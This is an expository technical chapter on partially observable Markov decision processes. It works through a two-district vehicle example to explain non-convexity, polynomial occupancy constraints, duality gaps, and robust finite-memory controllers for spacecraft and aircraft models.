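In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the controller receives an observation o, drawn with probability O(o|s), instead of the state s. Karl Johan Åström introduced the model in 1965. A memoryless policy π(a|o) chooses actions from the current observation alone. In state s it takes action a with probability Σ_o O(o|s)π(a|o), so two states that always produce the same observation get the same action probabilities.

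A controller with memory can keep a belief, which is the probability of each state given everything it has observed and done so far. As Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff explain in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (2026), the belief summarizes the whole history for the purpose of control. After action a and observation o, the belief b becomes

b′(s′) = O(o|s′) · Σ_s P(s′|s,a) · b(s) / N,

where N makes the probabilities add up to 1.

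For example, suppose the two-district vehicle's moves fail 10% of the time and a sensor reports the correct district 80% of the time. The vehicle starts in A and tries to move to B, so it is in B with probability 0.9 before the next reading. If the sensor then reports A, the probability of B falls to 0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or about 0.69.

### The vehicle that cannot tell A from B

Now suppose that moves always succeed, as in the original example, but the vehicle has no sensor at all. A memoryless policy then consists of a single number, the probability p of staying. The vehicle must be equally likely to stay in either district:

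x(A,stay) / [x(A,stay) + x(A,move)] = x(B,stay) / [x(B,stay) + x(B,move)].

Multiplying out and cancelling the common term leaves

x(A,stay) · x(B,move) = x(A,move) · x(B,stay).

When the vehicle can see its position, the possible occupancy measures form a triangle. The new equation restricts them to a curve through the triangle, from "always stay" to "always move". These two policies have occupancy measures (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0.526, 0, 0.474), which satisfy the equation because each makes both sides zero. At their midpoint, (0.5, 0.263, 0, 0.237), the left side is 0.118 and the right side is zero, so no memoryless policy produces it. The division formula would make the vehicle stay with probability 0.66 in A and never in B, which it can't do without knowing where it is.

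Solving the flow constraints for a given p gives the returns

J1 = p(1 − 0.9p) / (1.9 − 1.8p) and J2 = 0.9p(1 − p) / (1.9 − 1.8p).

Stakeholder 1 always does at least as well as stakeholder 2, because the vehicle starts in A. The max-min policy is therefore the one that maximizes J2. The slope of J2 is zero where

1.8p² − 3.8p + 1.9 = 0,

and the only solution between 0 and 1 is p = 0.813. The returns are (0.5, 0.313), compared with 0.474 each when the vehicle can see where it is.

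This is also the best memoryless policy for stakeholder 2 alone, who could get 0.9 with full observation. It has to randomize even for this single reward function, because both deterministic policies give stakeholder 2 nothing. The best policy for a single reward can also depend on the starting state. If the vehicle started in B, the best policy for stakeholder 2 would be to always stay.

In this example, one bit of memory is enough to recover the whole loss. Because moves are deterministic, the controller can use the bit to store the current district and flip it after each move. It can then follow any policy from the fully observed case, including the one that gives each stakeholder 0.474.

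### Equations for a maze

The same derivation works for any POMDP in which each state always produces the same observation. In each group of states that look alike, choose a reference state s₀. Every other state s in the group must satisfy

x(s,a) · ρ(s₀) = x(s₀,a) · ρ(s),

where ρ(s) is the total occupancy of s. One action per state needs no equation, because the probabilities add up to 1. With S states, O observations and A actions, this makes (S − O)(A − 1) quadratic equations, according to Müller and Montúfar (2022), in *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space*. The vehicle has one.

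If every policy visits every state, the equations describe exactly the set of possible occupancy measures. The vehicle can miss B, but only by always staying, which is a permitted policy anyway.

Noisy observations lead to polynomial inequalities. Suppose the vehicle sees a sign half the time when it is in B, and otherwise sees nothing, as in A. The probability of an action in B is then the average of its probability with the sign and its probability without it, and the second of these is also its probability in A. Since probabilities cannot be negative, each action must be at least half as likely in B as in A:

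2 · x(B,a) · ρ(A) ≥ x(A,a) · ρ(B), for each action a.

Under the best memoryless max-min policy, the agent always stays when it sees the sign and otherwise stays with probability 9/11. Each stakeholder gets 0.431, so even this unreliable sign recovers most of what stakeholder 2 lost.

Müller and Montúfar's maze has 13 cells, and the robot observes only which of the four neighbouring cells are open. This gives seven possible observations, so the program has 52 variables and 18 independent quadratic equations. The robot earns 1 for reaching the goal, and the next step takes it at random to one of two other cells, from which it must find its way back. With a discount factor of 0.999, a standard solver took about 0.03 seconds to find a policy with a return of 0.033, which means the robot reaches the goal about once every 30 steps.

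In several corridor cells that look alike, the policy goes left or right with probability close to one half each. The best direction is left in some of these cells and right in others. A robot that always chose the same direction could never get back to the goal from the two cells where it restarts.

The follow-up paper reports tests on random mazes with up to 199 cells and a discount factor of 0.9999. The program over occupancies reached about the same rewards as two other formulations in less time. The one that uses the value function as its unknown failed to converge on about 15% of problems with discount factors this high. The solver looks only for local optima, so it may not have found the best memoryless policy.

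### Why returns are ratios of polynomials

The formulas for J1 and J2 above are ratios of polynomials in p, and Müller and Montúfar show that returns in any finite POMDP have this form. For a given policy, the state occupancies solve a linear system with one equation per state. By Cramer's rule, each occupancy is a ratio of two determinants.

The row for a state contains the transition probabilities out of it, which are linear in the action probabilities used there. Each term of a determinant is a product of one entry from every row. If we vary the action probabilities for one observation and fix all the others, only the rows of states that can produce that observation change, so the degree of the polynomials is at most the number of such states. Multiplying ρ(s) by the probability of the action to get x(s,a) keeps the degree within that limit, because Cramer's rule has replaced the row for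 s in the numerator with the starting distribution.

The vehicle has two states with the same observation, so the degree is at most 2. The numerators of J1 and J2 are quadratic, but the squared terms in the denominator cancel.

If an observation identifies the state, the degree is 1. A ratio of two linear functions cannot have a peak inside an interval, so for a single reward function some best policy is deterministic after that observation. If several states share an observation, a best policy may need to randomize, but according to earlier work that Müller and Montúfar cite, it needs no more actions than there are states sharing the observation.

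### How many local optima there can be

A ratio of higher-degree polynomials can have several peaks, and a training method that climbs the nearest peak may miss the best policy. Müller and Montúfar bound the number of critical points, which are the policies at which no small permitted change has a first-order effect on the return. For a controller that observes nothing and has two actions, there are at most S critical points with p strictly between 0 and 1, and at most S + 2 counting p = 0 and p = 1, unless the numbers in the model have a special relationship. The equation for the peak of J2 has two solutions, as the bound allows, but one of them is 1.30, which is not a probability.

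For controllers with several observations, the bound depends on how many states each observation involves and which actions the policy never uses. It can rule out large families of policies. In an example with two states, two actions and the same kind of unreliable sign as above, an optimal policy must be deterministic after seeing nothing or after seeing the sign, and the bound narrows the search to two edges of the square of possible policies.

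Policy gradient ascent, a standard method, can get stuck at a suboptimal policy even in this tiny problem. Müller and Montúfar ran it from 15 random starting points, and five runs ended at a policy with a return of 0.747, although the best is 0.833. The solver for the polynomial program found the best policy in 0.01 seconds, and a further calculation certified that it was globally optimal. Such certificates can be computed for small polynomial programs, whereas solving a linear program produces one automatically.

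Anderson and Montúfar (2026), in *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in POMDPs*, looked at how common this problem is. They generated random POMDPs and ran policy gradient ascent from 50 random starting points on each. The runs typically reached several distinct local optima, and the average number of optima rose with the number of states. On comparable problems with full observation, the runs hardly differed. Giving the controller some memory narrowed the differences but did not remove them.

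### Where convexity is lost

Even under partial observation, the set of achievable returns is convex if the controller has unlimited memory. Given any two policies, the controller can toss a coin at the start, remember the result, and follow the chosen policy forever. Its returns are then halfway between those of the two policies.

The controller doesn't need to toss the coin at the start. By Kuhn's theorem from game theory, a player who never forgets past observations and actions can reproduce any such lottery by randomizing separately at each step. Main and Randour (2022), in *Different strokes in randomised strategies*, stress that this holds even if the player cannot see the full state.

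Unlimited memory also gives a linear program, with beliefs in place of states. The unknown x(b,a) is the discounted share of time spent holding belief b and taking action a, and its reward is Σ_s b(s)r(s,a), the expected reward under that belief. The flow constraints have the same form as before. When the vehicle's moves are deterministic and its starting state is known, the only possible beliefs are "certainly in A" and "certainly in B", so this program is the original four-variable one.

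In most models, however, the number of beliefs is infinite. If the vehicle has no sensor and its moves fail 10% of the time, its probability of being in A after n attempts to move is 0.5 + 0.5(−0.8)ⁿ. The first three values are 0.1, 0.82 and 0.244, and no value repeats. An exact program would need variables for all of these beliefs.

Limiting a controller's memory makes the problem finite but can make it non-convex. A controller that mixes two policies with k memory states each may need up to 2k memory states, because it must remember both which policy it is following and that policy's current memory state. For example, "always stay" and "always move" are memoryless policies (k = 1), but choosing between them with equal probability at the start requires a second memory state. Main and Randour show that Kuhn's theorem fails for finite memory, so what a controller can do depends on whether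 it randomizes its initial memory state, its actions or its memory updates.

Müller and Montúfar's equations still apply to controllers with limited memory if we treat the memory as part of the state and the observation. A controller that remembers the last k observations is memoryless in this larger model. But the model grows quickly with k, and the equations are still polynomial.

How much memory is enough depends on which facts affect the choice of action. In one of Kutay and colleagues' examples, a controller has to name the position of an object that drifts around a ring of K places. The first reading gives the position, and each later reading gives it with probability q. Otherwise the reading gives only the latest movement. With perfect memory the controller is always right. With B bits, it loses at least

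γ(1 − q)(1 − 2ᴮ/K)

of its return on our scale, and some controller achieves exactly this if 2ᴮ divides K. For 16 places, q = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, three bits cost the controller 0.36 of a possible return of 1, while four bits cost it nothing.

### How hard the exact problems are

Known results in the theory of computation reflect the loss of a finite convex program. They address different questions, depending on how much memory the controller has and how long the process runs.

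| Policies allowed | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited memory, infinite horizon | Can a policy reach a goal with at least a given probability? | undecidable |
| Unlimited memory, finite horizon | What is the best policy? | PSPACE-complete |
| Memoryless and randomized, infinite horizon | Can a policy reach a goal with at least a given probability? | complete for the existential theory of the reals |
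| Fixed amount of memory, infinite horizon | Can policies bring the probability of reaching a goal as close to 1 as we like? | NP-complete |

The question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every model, as Omid Madani and colleagues proved in 2003. Discounting makes the practical problem more tractable, because a planner can ignore the distant future. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first 44 steps contributes less than 0.01 to a return. A finite calculation can therefore approximate the best return as closely as we like, though it may take impractically long.

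Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved the finite-horizon result in 1987. Problems in PSPACE can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, but the hardest of them probably take exponential time.

Müller and Montúfar cite a 2012 proof that the problem is NP-hard for memoryless policies. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) describes a more exact result, that the problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Such problems form the class called the existential theory of the reals, which contains NP and lies within PSPACE. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) studies this class in detail for models whose transition probabilities are unknown.

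A memoryless policy fits that setting because its action probabilities are the unknowns. For example, x(1 − x)y is the probability of a path through three states where the first two look alike but the controller must take one action in the first and the other in the second. Shifting and scaling can turn almost any polynomial into a sum of such terms, which is then the probability of reaching a goal.

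The vehicle example shows why this class may be harder than NP. Every "yes" answer to a problem in NP has a short proof that is quick to check. With full observation, a linear program with rational data has a rational solution that can serve as this proof. Without observation, the probability of staying that is best for stakeholder 2 is (19 − √19)/18, which is irrational. In larger problems, the best probabilities can be roots of much more complicated polynomials.

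Jansen and colleagues also note that if the number of unknown probabilities is fixed, the problem can be solved in time polynomial in the number of states. A controller with two actions and three possible observations has three probabilities to choose, however large the maze. The last row of the table comes from *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024), which concerns near-certain success, a simpler question than whether a policy can reach an exact threshold such as 70%.

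### What happens to multipliers

Without convexity, the Lagrangian dual from the language-model case still gives an upper bound on the best return, but Paternain and colleagues point out that this bound may not be reachable. Whether the bound exceeds the best return depends on the shape of the Pareto frontier.

There is no gap for the vehicle's two original stakeholders, because the frontier without sight or memory curves outwards. If stakeholder 2 demands 0.3, the best J1 falls from 0.667 with full sight to 0.582 without sight or memory, and the multiplier rises from 1.11 to 3.13. A small increase in the demand therefore lowers the best J1 almost three times as much when position is hidden. The multiplier grows without limit as the demand approaches 0.313, and no memoryless policy can meet a higher demand.

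A third stakeholder changes this. Suppose a courier earns 1 for each step on which the vehicle moves, so J3 = 1 − p, and demands a return of 0.5. The vehicle can then stay at most half the time, and the best J1 is 0.275. For a multiplier λ, the Lagrangian is

J1 + λ(J3 − 0.5).

J1 is convex in p, so the maximum is always at p = 0 or p = 1. The dual function is the larger of 1 − 0.5λ and 0.5λ, and its minimum is 0.5, at λ = 1. The duality gap is 0.5 − 0.275 = 0.225.

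No multiplier leads to the best policy, p = 0.5. A training method that adjusts λ would keep switching between "always stay" and "always move". In the fully observed case, a single memoryless policy had the average occupancy measure over such a cycle, but here none does.

A lottery over policies can achieve the dual value of 0.5. If the operator tosses a fair coin before installing the controller and installs either "always stay" or "always move", stakeholder 1 and the courier each have an expected return of 0.5. Lotteries over memoryless policies close the duality gap in general, because they make the set of expected returns convex. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2025) uses Carathéodory's theorem to show that with d objectives, a lottery over d + 1 policies is enough to match any point in such a set. The drawback is that in every run, either stakeholder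 1 or the courier gets nothing.

Other restrictions on policies can also create duality gaps, even when the controller sees the state. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) notes that the usual proof of strong duality fails for deterministic policies because their occupancy measures do not form a convex set. For example, when the vehicle sees the full state and must satisfy J2 ≥ 0.3, "relocate" is the only feasible deterministic memoryless policy, so the best J1 is zero while the dual value is still 2/3. The paper proves that the gap disappears in some models with continuous states, where no single state has positive probability.

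### Welfare guarantees without convexity

Some of the fairness guarantees from earlier cases also fail. In those cases, a Nash policy gives each of n stakeholders at least 1/n of their best return. The proof moves the occupancy measure a small step towards another policy's, but here that step may leave the set of possible occupancy measures. Stakeholder 1 and the courier could each get a return of 1 if the vehicle served only them, so under the guarantee each would get at least 0.5. The best memoryless Nash policy stays with probability 0.52 and gives them only 0.29 and 0.48.

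Infeasible demands may also lack a certificate of infeasibility. If stakeholder 1 and the courier each demand 0.4, no memoryless policy can satisfy both, because the best max-min return for the pair is 0.36. In a fully observed problem, a set of weights would prove this, but no such weights exist here. The coin toss before installation gives both of them 0.5, so no weighting of their returns can rule out the demands. Without a slower method that handles the polynomials directly, the planner can tell stakeholders only that the search found no suitable policy.

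A promise about a particular policy's returns is still easy to check. Once the action probabilities are fixed, the POMDP is an ordinary Markov chain, and a system of linear equations gives every stakeholder's return. It is harder to show that no other policy could give them more. The fully observed linear program provides an upper bound, because a controller that sees the state can do at least as well as one that doesn't. For the first two stakeholders, the bound on max-min welfare is 0.474 and the best memoryless policy achieves 0.313. In this case, one bit of memory would close the gap, even without the missing sensor.

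## Spacecraft with uncertain sensors: computing controllers without convexity

A spacecraft can follow any of 36 planned trajectories around the Earth without using fuel, and can switch to a nearby one to avoid another object. It observes its own position only roughly, and nobody knows exactly how often a switch fails or a sensor misplaces an object. In *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* (2020), Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues computed controllers that avoid close encounters for every error rate within a given range.

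The program over occupancy measures cannot handle this problem directly, because partial observation with limited memory makes the problem non-convex and uncertain probabilities give each policy many possible occupancy measures. Several methods address partial observation alone, with different guarantees.

### Linear programs over a few beliefs

If the controller has unlimited memory, the program is linear, but it usually needs variables for infinitely many beliefs. *Approximate Linear Programming for Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Poupart, Malhotra and colleagues, 2015) uses a finite set of beliefs instead, including the belief that assigns probability 1 to each state in turn. When the controller would reach a belief outside the set, the program replaces it with a random choice among beliefs in the set, with probabilities chosen so that their weighted average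 equals the missing belief. Limits on returns remain linear constraints.

Suppose the two-district vehicle has no sensor and its moves fail 10% of the time. After the first move, the correct belief is "90% in B". If the program includes only the beliefs "certainly in A" and "certainly in B", it replaces this belief with a 90% chance of being certain of B and a 10% chance of being certain of A. The controller can then use information that the real vehicle lacks, so the program's upper bound on stakeholder 2's return is too high, at 0.89. Adding the belief "90% in B" lowers the bound to 0.81, which is the true optimum because a controller that tries to move once and then stays achieves it.

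Poupart and colleagues prove that the program's value is an upper bound on the best objective. The solution also defines a controller with one memory state per belief in the set, and solving a system of linear equations gives its true returns. With only the two certain beliefs, stakeholder 2's true return is 0.75. The optimum is therefore between 0.75 and 0.89, and the planner can add beliefs until the gap is small enough.

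A controller that meets a limit in the program may violate it in the full model. To correct this, binary search is used to tighten the program's limit until the controller's true return meets the original limit.

On nine test problems with up to 1,945 states and a time limit of about 1,000 seconds, the upper bound equaled the controller's true value on three, including the largest. On another, the controller had a value of 547 and the bound was 607. The earlier method of Kim, Lee and colleagues in *Point-Based Value Iteration for Constrained POMDPs* found no policy within the limits on five of the nine.

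### Mixing whole policies

Column generation builds a lottery over complete policies. Kirk Yost and Alan Washburn applied it to POMDPs in 2000, and Walraven and Spaan (2018), in *Column Generation Algorithms for Constrained POMDPs*, analysed it and made it faster. Each round has three steps:

1. A small linear program finds the best lottery over the policies found so far that meets the limit. It also gives the limit's multiplier λ.
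2. An ordinary POMDP solver finds the best policy for the objective plus λ times the limited return, ignoring the limit itself.
3. The planner adds this policy to the list and starts again, stopping when λ no longer changes.

The current lottery's value is a lower bound on the optimum, and the Lagrangian at λ gives an upper bound.

In the previous section's example, a courier demanded a return of 0.5 from the vehicle's movements, while stakeholder 1 wanted it to stay in A. If the list starts with "always move", stakeholder 1 gets 0 and the courier gets 1. The limit isn't binding, so λ = 0, and the best policy for stakeholder 1 alone is "always stay". The best lottery over these two policies is the earlier fair coin toss, with J1 = 0.5 and λ = 1. No step rewards both parties, so J1 + J3 cannot exceed 1, and the upper bound is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The lottery reaches this bound, so it is optimal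 even among controllers with unlimited memory.

Walraven and Spaan prove that the method always reaches an optimum if the planning horizon is finite and the solver in the second step is exact. Because exact solvers are slow, the two use an approximate one and compute a valid upper bound separately. The method also suits many independent agents that share one limit, and at most one of them then needs a lottery. An example is a set of bridges that share a maintenance budget, where inspectors can only partly observe each bridge's condition.

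These limits all apply to averages calculated from the starting belief. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) traces some counterintuitive behaviour of the resulting policies to a failure of Bellman's principle. In the otter case, the same failure made fair policies look unfair later. The paper proposes a new formulation that restores the principle.

Robots that plan while they operate may also have to act before the calculation is finished. According to *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2024), online planners based on occupancy programs guarantee that their limits are met only once the search has converged. The paper's method removes dangerous actions from the search tree during the search. If the robot has to stop planning early, the remaining actions are safe with respect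 to the futures it has examined.

### Controllers with a fixed memory

A finite-state controller with few memory states is easier to store and run. The planner chooses the number of memory states and, as in the maze case, adds them to the model so that the controller counts as memoryless. The unknowns are the action probabilities π(a|o) and the expected total reward V(s) from each state. The program maximizes V at the start, subject to

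V(s) ≤ Σ_a π(a|o) · [r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) · V(s′)], for every state s,

where o is the observation in state s. Each further stakeholder needs their own V but shares the same π, and a limit is a minimum on that V at the start.

The products of π and V make this a non-convex quadratic program. *Robust Policy Synthesis for Uncertain POMDPs via Convex Optimization* (Suilen, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) uses an encoding similar to one that Christopher Amato, Daniel Bernstein and Shlomo Zilberstein published in 2006. Local solvers for such programs can find a good controller, but they do not prove that it is optimal.

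An exact search can show this if the controller has finitely many possible designs. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025) combines a logic solver with a model checker, a program that computes exact or near-exact values for Markov models. The logic solver fixes some of the controller's choices, such as its actions after two of five observations. The model checker then lets the remaining choices depend on the full state, which gives an ordinary MDP and an upper bound on the value of every controller that shares the fixed choices. If this bound misses the target, the solver discards all those controllers. The search ends with a suitable controller or a proof that none exists.

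With 30 minutes per problem, the method solved 262 of 372 benchmarks. The next best tool solved 129, though it did not support every type of problem. The proofs cover only deterministic controllers of a chosen size. This can be a serious restriction, since the vehicle without a sensor or memory had to randomize to give stakeholder 2 any return. The extra constraints in this work also apply to the controller's form, such as the maximum size of a decision tree, rather than to several stakeholders' returns.

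### What a wrong model can cost

Like the proofs in guaranteed-safe AI proposals, these guarantees describe a model, so they are only as reliable as the model's probabilities. We can bound the effect of small errors in those probabilities. Suppose that for every state and action, the true distribution of the next state differs from the modelled one by at most ε in total variation, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than ε.

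Run the same policy from the same start in the model and in reality. While the two runs have the same history, the policy chooses its actions in the same way, and we can pair the random outcomes so that the next states differ with probability at most ε. By step t, the runs have separated with probability at most tε. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the expected rewards at step t therefore differ by at most tε, and the normalized returns differ by at most

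Σ_t (1−γ)γᵗ · tε = γε/(1−γ).

For γ = 0.9 this is 9ε. With ε = 0.01, a policy with a predicted return of 0.30 may have a true return of only 0.21. The result also holds for partially observed models if ε covers errors in the observation probabilities too.

The loss can come close to this bound. If the real vehicle has an unmodelled 1% chance of breaking down permanently at each step, stakeholder 1's return under "remain" falls from 1 to 0.917. The policy that should give stakeholder 2 a return of 0.30 gives 0.257 instead.

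A planner can keep the promise by requiring 0.39 in the model instead of 0.30, which lowers J1 from 0.667 to 0.567. The margin has to be much larger when the future counts for more. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, the bound is 0.99, which guarantees almost nothing. Better data reduce ε, but estimating one success rate to within 0.01 with 95% confidence can take about 9,600 trials.

### One policy for many models

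When errors may be large, planners can specify a set of possible models and look for a policy whose guarantees hold in all of them. The plain occupancy program then no longer works, even if the controller observes the full state.

Suppose the controller observes the vehicle's position, but each move succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.5 and 1. This probability appears in the flow constraints, and the only occupancy measure that satisfies them for every possible value is the one produced by always choosing "remain". Each value therefore needs its own occupancy measure. All of these measures must come from the same policy, because the controller cannot observe which value is correct. The unknown probability is in effect a hidden part of the state, and it adds quadratic equations like those in the maze.

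If stakeholder 2 demands 0.3 in every model, the vehicle can leave A with probability 2/21 at each step and then stay in B. The following table compares this policy with a lottery at the start that chooses "relocate" with probability 0.37 and "remain" otherwise. Under "relocate", the vehicle keeps trying to move until it succeeds.

| Policy | Returns if half of moves succeed | Returns if all moves succeed |
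|---|---|---|
| Leave A with probability 2/21 | (0.63, 0.30) | (0.49, 0.46) |
| Lottery at the start | (0.63, 0.30) | (0.63, 0.33) |

The two policies have the same occupancy measure in the first model but not in the second. The lottery guarantees stakeholder 1 a return of 0.63, while no memoryless policy can guarantee more than about 0.49. The division formula would turn the lottery into the first policy and lose the higher guarantee.

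The worst model also differs between stakeholders. Stakeholder 1 does worst when moves always succeed, because the vehicle leaves A sooner, and stakeholder 2 does worst when half the moves fail. This conflict doesn't arise with a single reward function. In that case, if the errors for different states and actions are independent, robust value iteration finds the best policy by assuming the worst next-state distribution at every update.

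Multipliers do not solve the problem for memoryless policies. In this example the Lagrangian dual gives 0.63, a gap of 0.14 above the best memoryless guarantee. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization*, the 2025 paper from the language-model case, found such a gap and therefore optimizes the policy directly, without multipliers.

For a finite set of models, the exact search by Heck and colleagues can find a robust policy or prove that none exists. It solved 43 of 82 robust problems, as many as the best existing tool, although each solved 16 that the other did not. It also solved 77 of 112 problems that required the robust policy to be a small decision tree, while a standard logic encoding solved 24. In one of these problems, a robot had to collect four rocks on a six-by-six grid wherever they were. An earlier algorithm had found no single policy that worked for every arrangement. The new method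 found a five-node tree under which the robot's tendency to slip left makes it spiral over the whole grid.

### Linearize, solve and check

Finite sets are too restrictive for the spacecraft because its sensors' error probabilities can take any value in an interval. Cubuktepe and colleagues start from the quadratic program for a controller with fixed memory. The inequality for V(s) must hold for every distribution within the intervals, which gives infinitely many constraints.

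The first step is to split each decision into two stages, so that the controller chooses an action at one state and the uncertain outcome is resolved at the next, where there is no choice to make. The unknown probabilities then never multiply the unknown policy. At an uncertain state, only the worst distribution matters, which is the one that shifts as much probability as possible to successors with low V. Finding it is a small linear program, so its dual can replace the infinite list of constraints with a finite one without any approximation.

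The products of π and V remain. If the current values are π̂ and V̂, the method replaces each product πV with

π̂V + V̂π − π̂V̂,

which is linear in the unknowns. The error is (π − π̂)(V − V̂), so it is small as long as both stay close to their current values. If they change from 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.6 and 0.7, for example, the approximation gives 0.41 instead of 0.42. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

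1. Solve the linearized program, allowing only limited changes from the current solution. Penalty variables let it violate some constraints at a high cost, so that it always has a solution.
2. Fix the new policy and use a model checker to compute its true value under the worst probabilities in the intervals.
3. If this value meets the target, stop. If it is better than before, accept the policy and allow larger changes. Otherwise go back to the previous policy and allow only smaller changes.

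A controller that passes the check meets its target throughout the intervals, even though the linear program was only approximate. A failed search does not prove that no such controller exists, because the method may have reached a local optimum. The planner can try again from another policy.

Suilen and colleagues had earlier used conservative convex approximations. As Jansen and colleagues explain, a solution with zero penalties is then valid for the original program, while the linearized method needs the separate check. But the earlier method can produce very large programs, because it lists every corner of the set of possible distributions, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of possible next states. Its policies were also memoryless.

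The earlier method took much longer when uncertainty was greater, even in searches that succeeded. In an aircraft model with 175,861 states, Suilen and colleagues varied the probability that an observation of the other aircraft is correct. The table gives the time the solver needed to reach each target, with a limit of one hour.

| Required probability of no collision | Observations correct 95% of the time | Between 90% and 95% | Between 75% and 95% |
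|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 s | 40 s | 107 s |
| 0.93 | 137 s | 637 s | 1,314 s |
| 0.95 | 274 s | 1,476 s | none found |
| 0.97 | 340 s | none found | none found |

### Spacecraft and aircraft

In the spacecraft study, the probability of completing an intended switch and the probability of locating objects correctly could each be between 0.50 and 0.95. The smallest model divided each trajectory into 200 points, of which the spacecraft could distinguish only 40. This model had 36,048 states, and the version with five memory states had 349,480.

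Memory improved the results considerably. In the trajectories that Cubuktepe and colleagues show, the memoryless controller switched 17 times, while the controller with five memory states switched only four times. Memory also cut the average trajectory from 375 steps to 188. After 20 minutes of computation, the models with more memory or finer time steps had safer controllers, although the smallest model converged sooner.

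Planning for the intervals took roughly ten times as long as planning for exact probabilities. But when the researchers tested controllers planned for exact probabilities against the worst probabilities in the intervals, the controllers missed their target in every case, and the probability of a close encounter rose by as much as 60 percentage points.

When the goal was to save fuel, the researchers narrowed the intervals to between 0.90 and 0.95. Five memory states then reduced the expected cost, which combined fuel use with a large penalty for any close encounter, from 178 to 153 newton-seconds. Numerical problems in the checking step prevented results for the two models with finer time steps.

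The aircraft model had 476,009 states. The pilot responded to advice with a probability between 0.70 and 0.90, and the other aircraft accelerated in a given direction with a probability in one of three ranges. The method found a locally optimal controller within minutes for each range. The earlier method ran out of memory on all three, though the two methods performed similarly on smaller models.

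The paper gives success probabilities of 0.997 for the widest range (0.2 to 0.8), 0.976 for the middle one and 0.76 for the narrowest (0.4 to 0.6). These values are probably in reverse order, because a controller that achieves 0.997 throughout the widest range would achieve at least that in the narrowest, where the method reportedly found nothing better than 0.76. The controller computed for the narrowest range had a success probability of only 0.55 when the researchers tested it against the widest. If the order is reversed, planning for the widest range would have raised this to 0.76.
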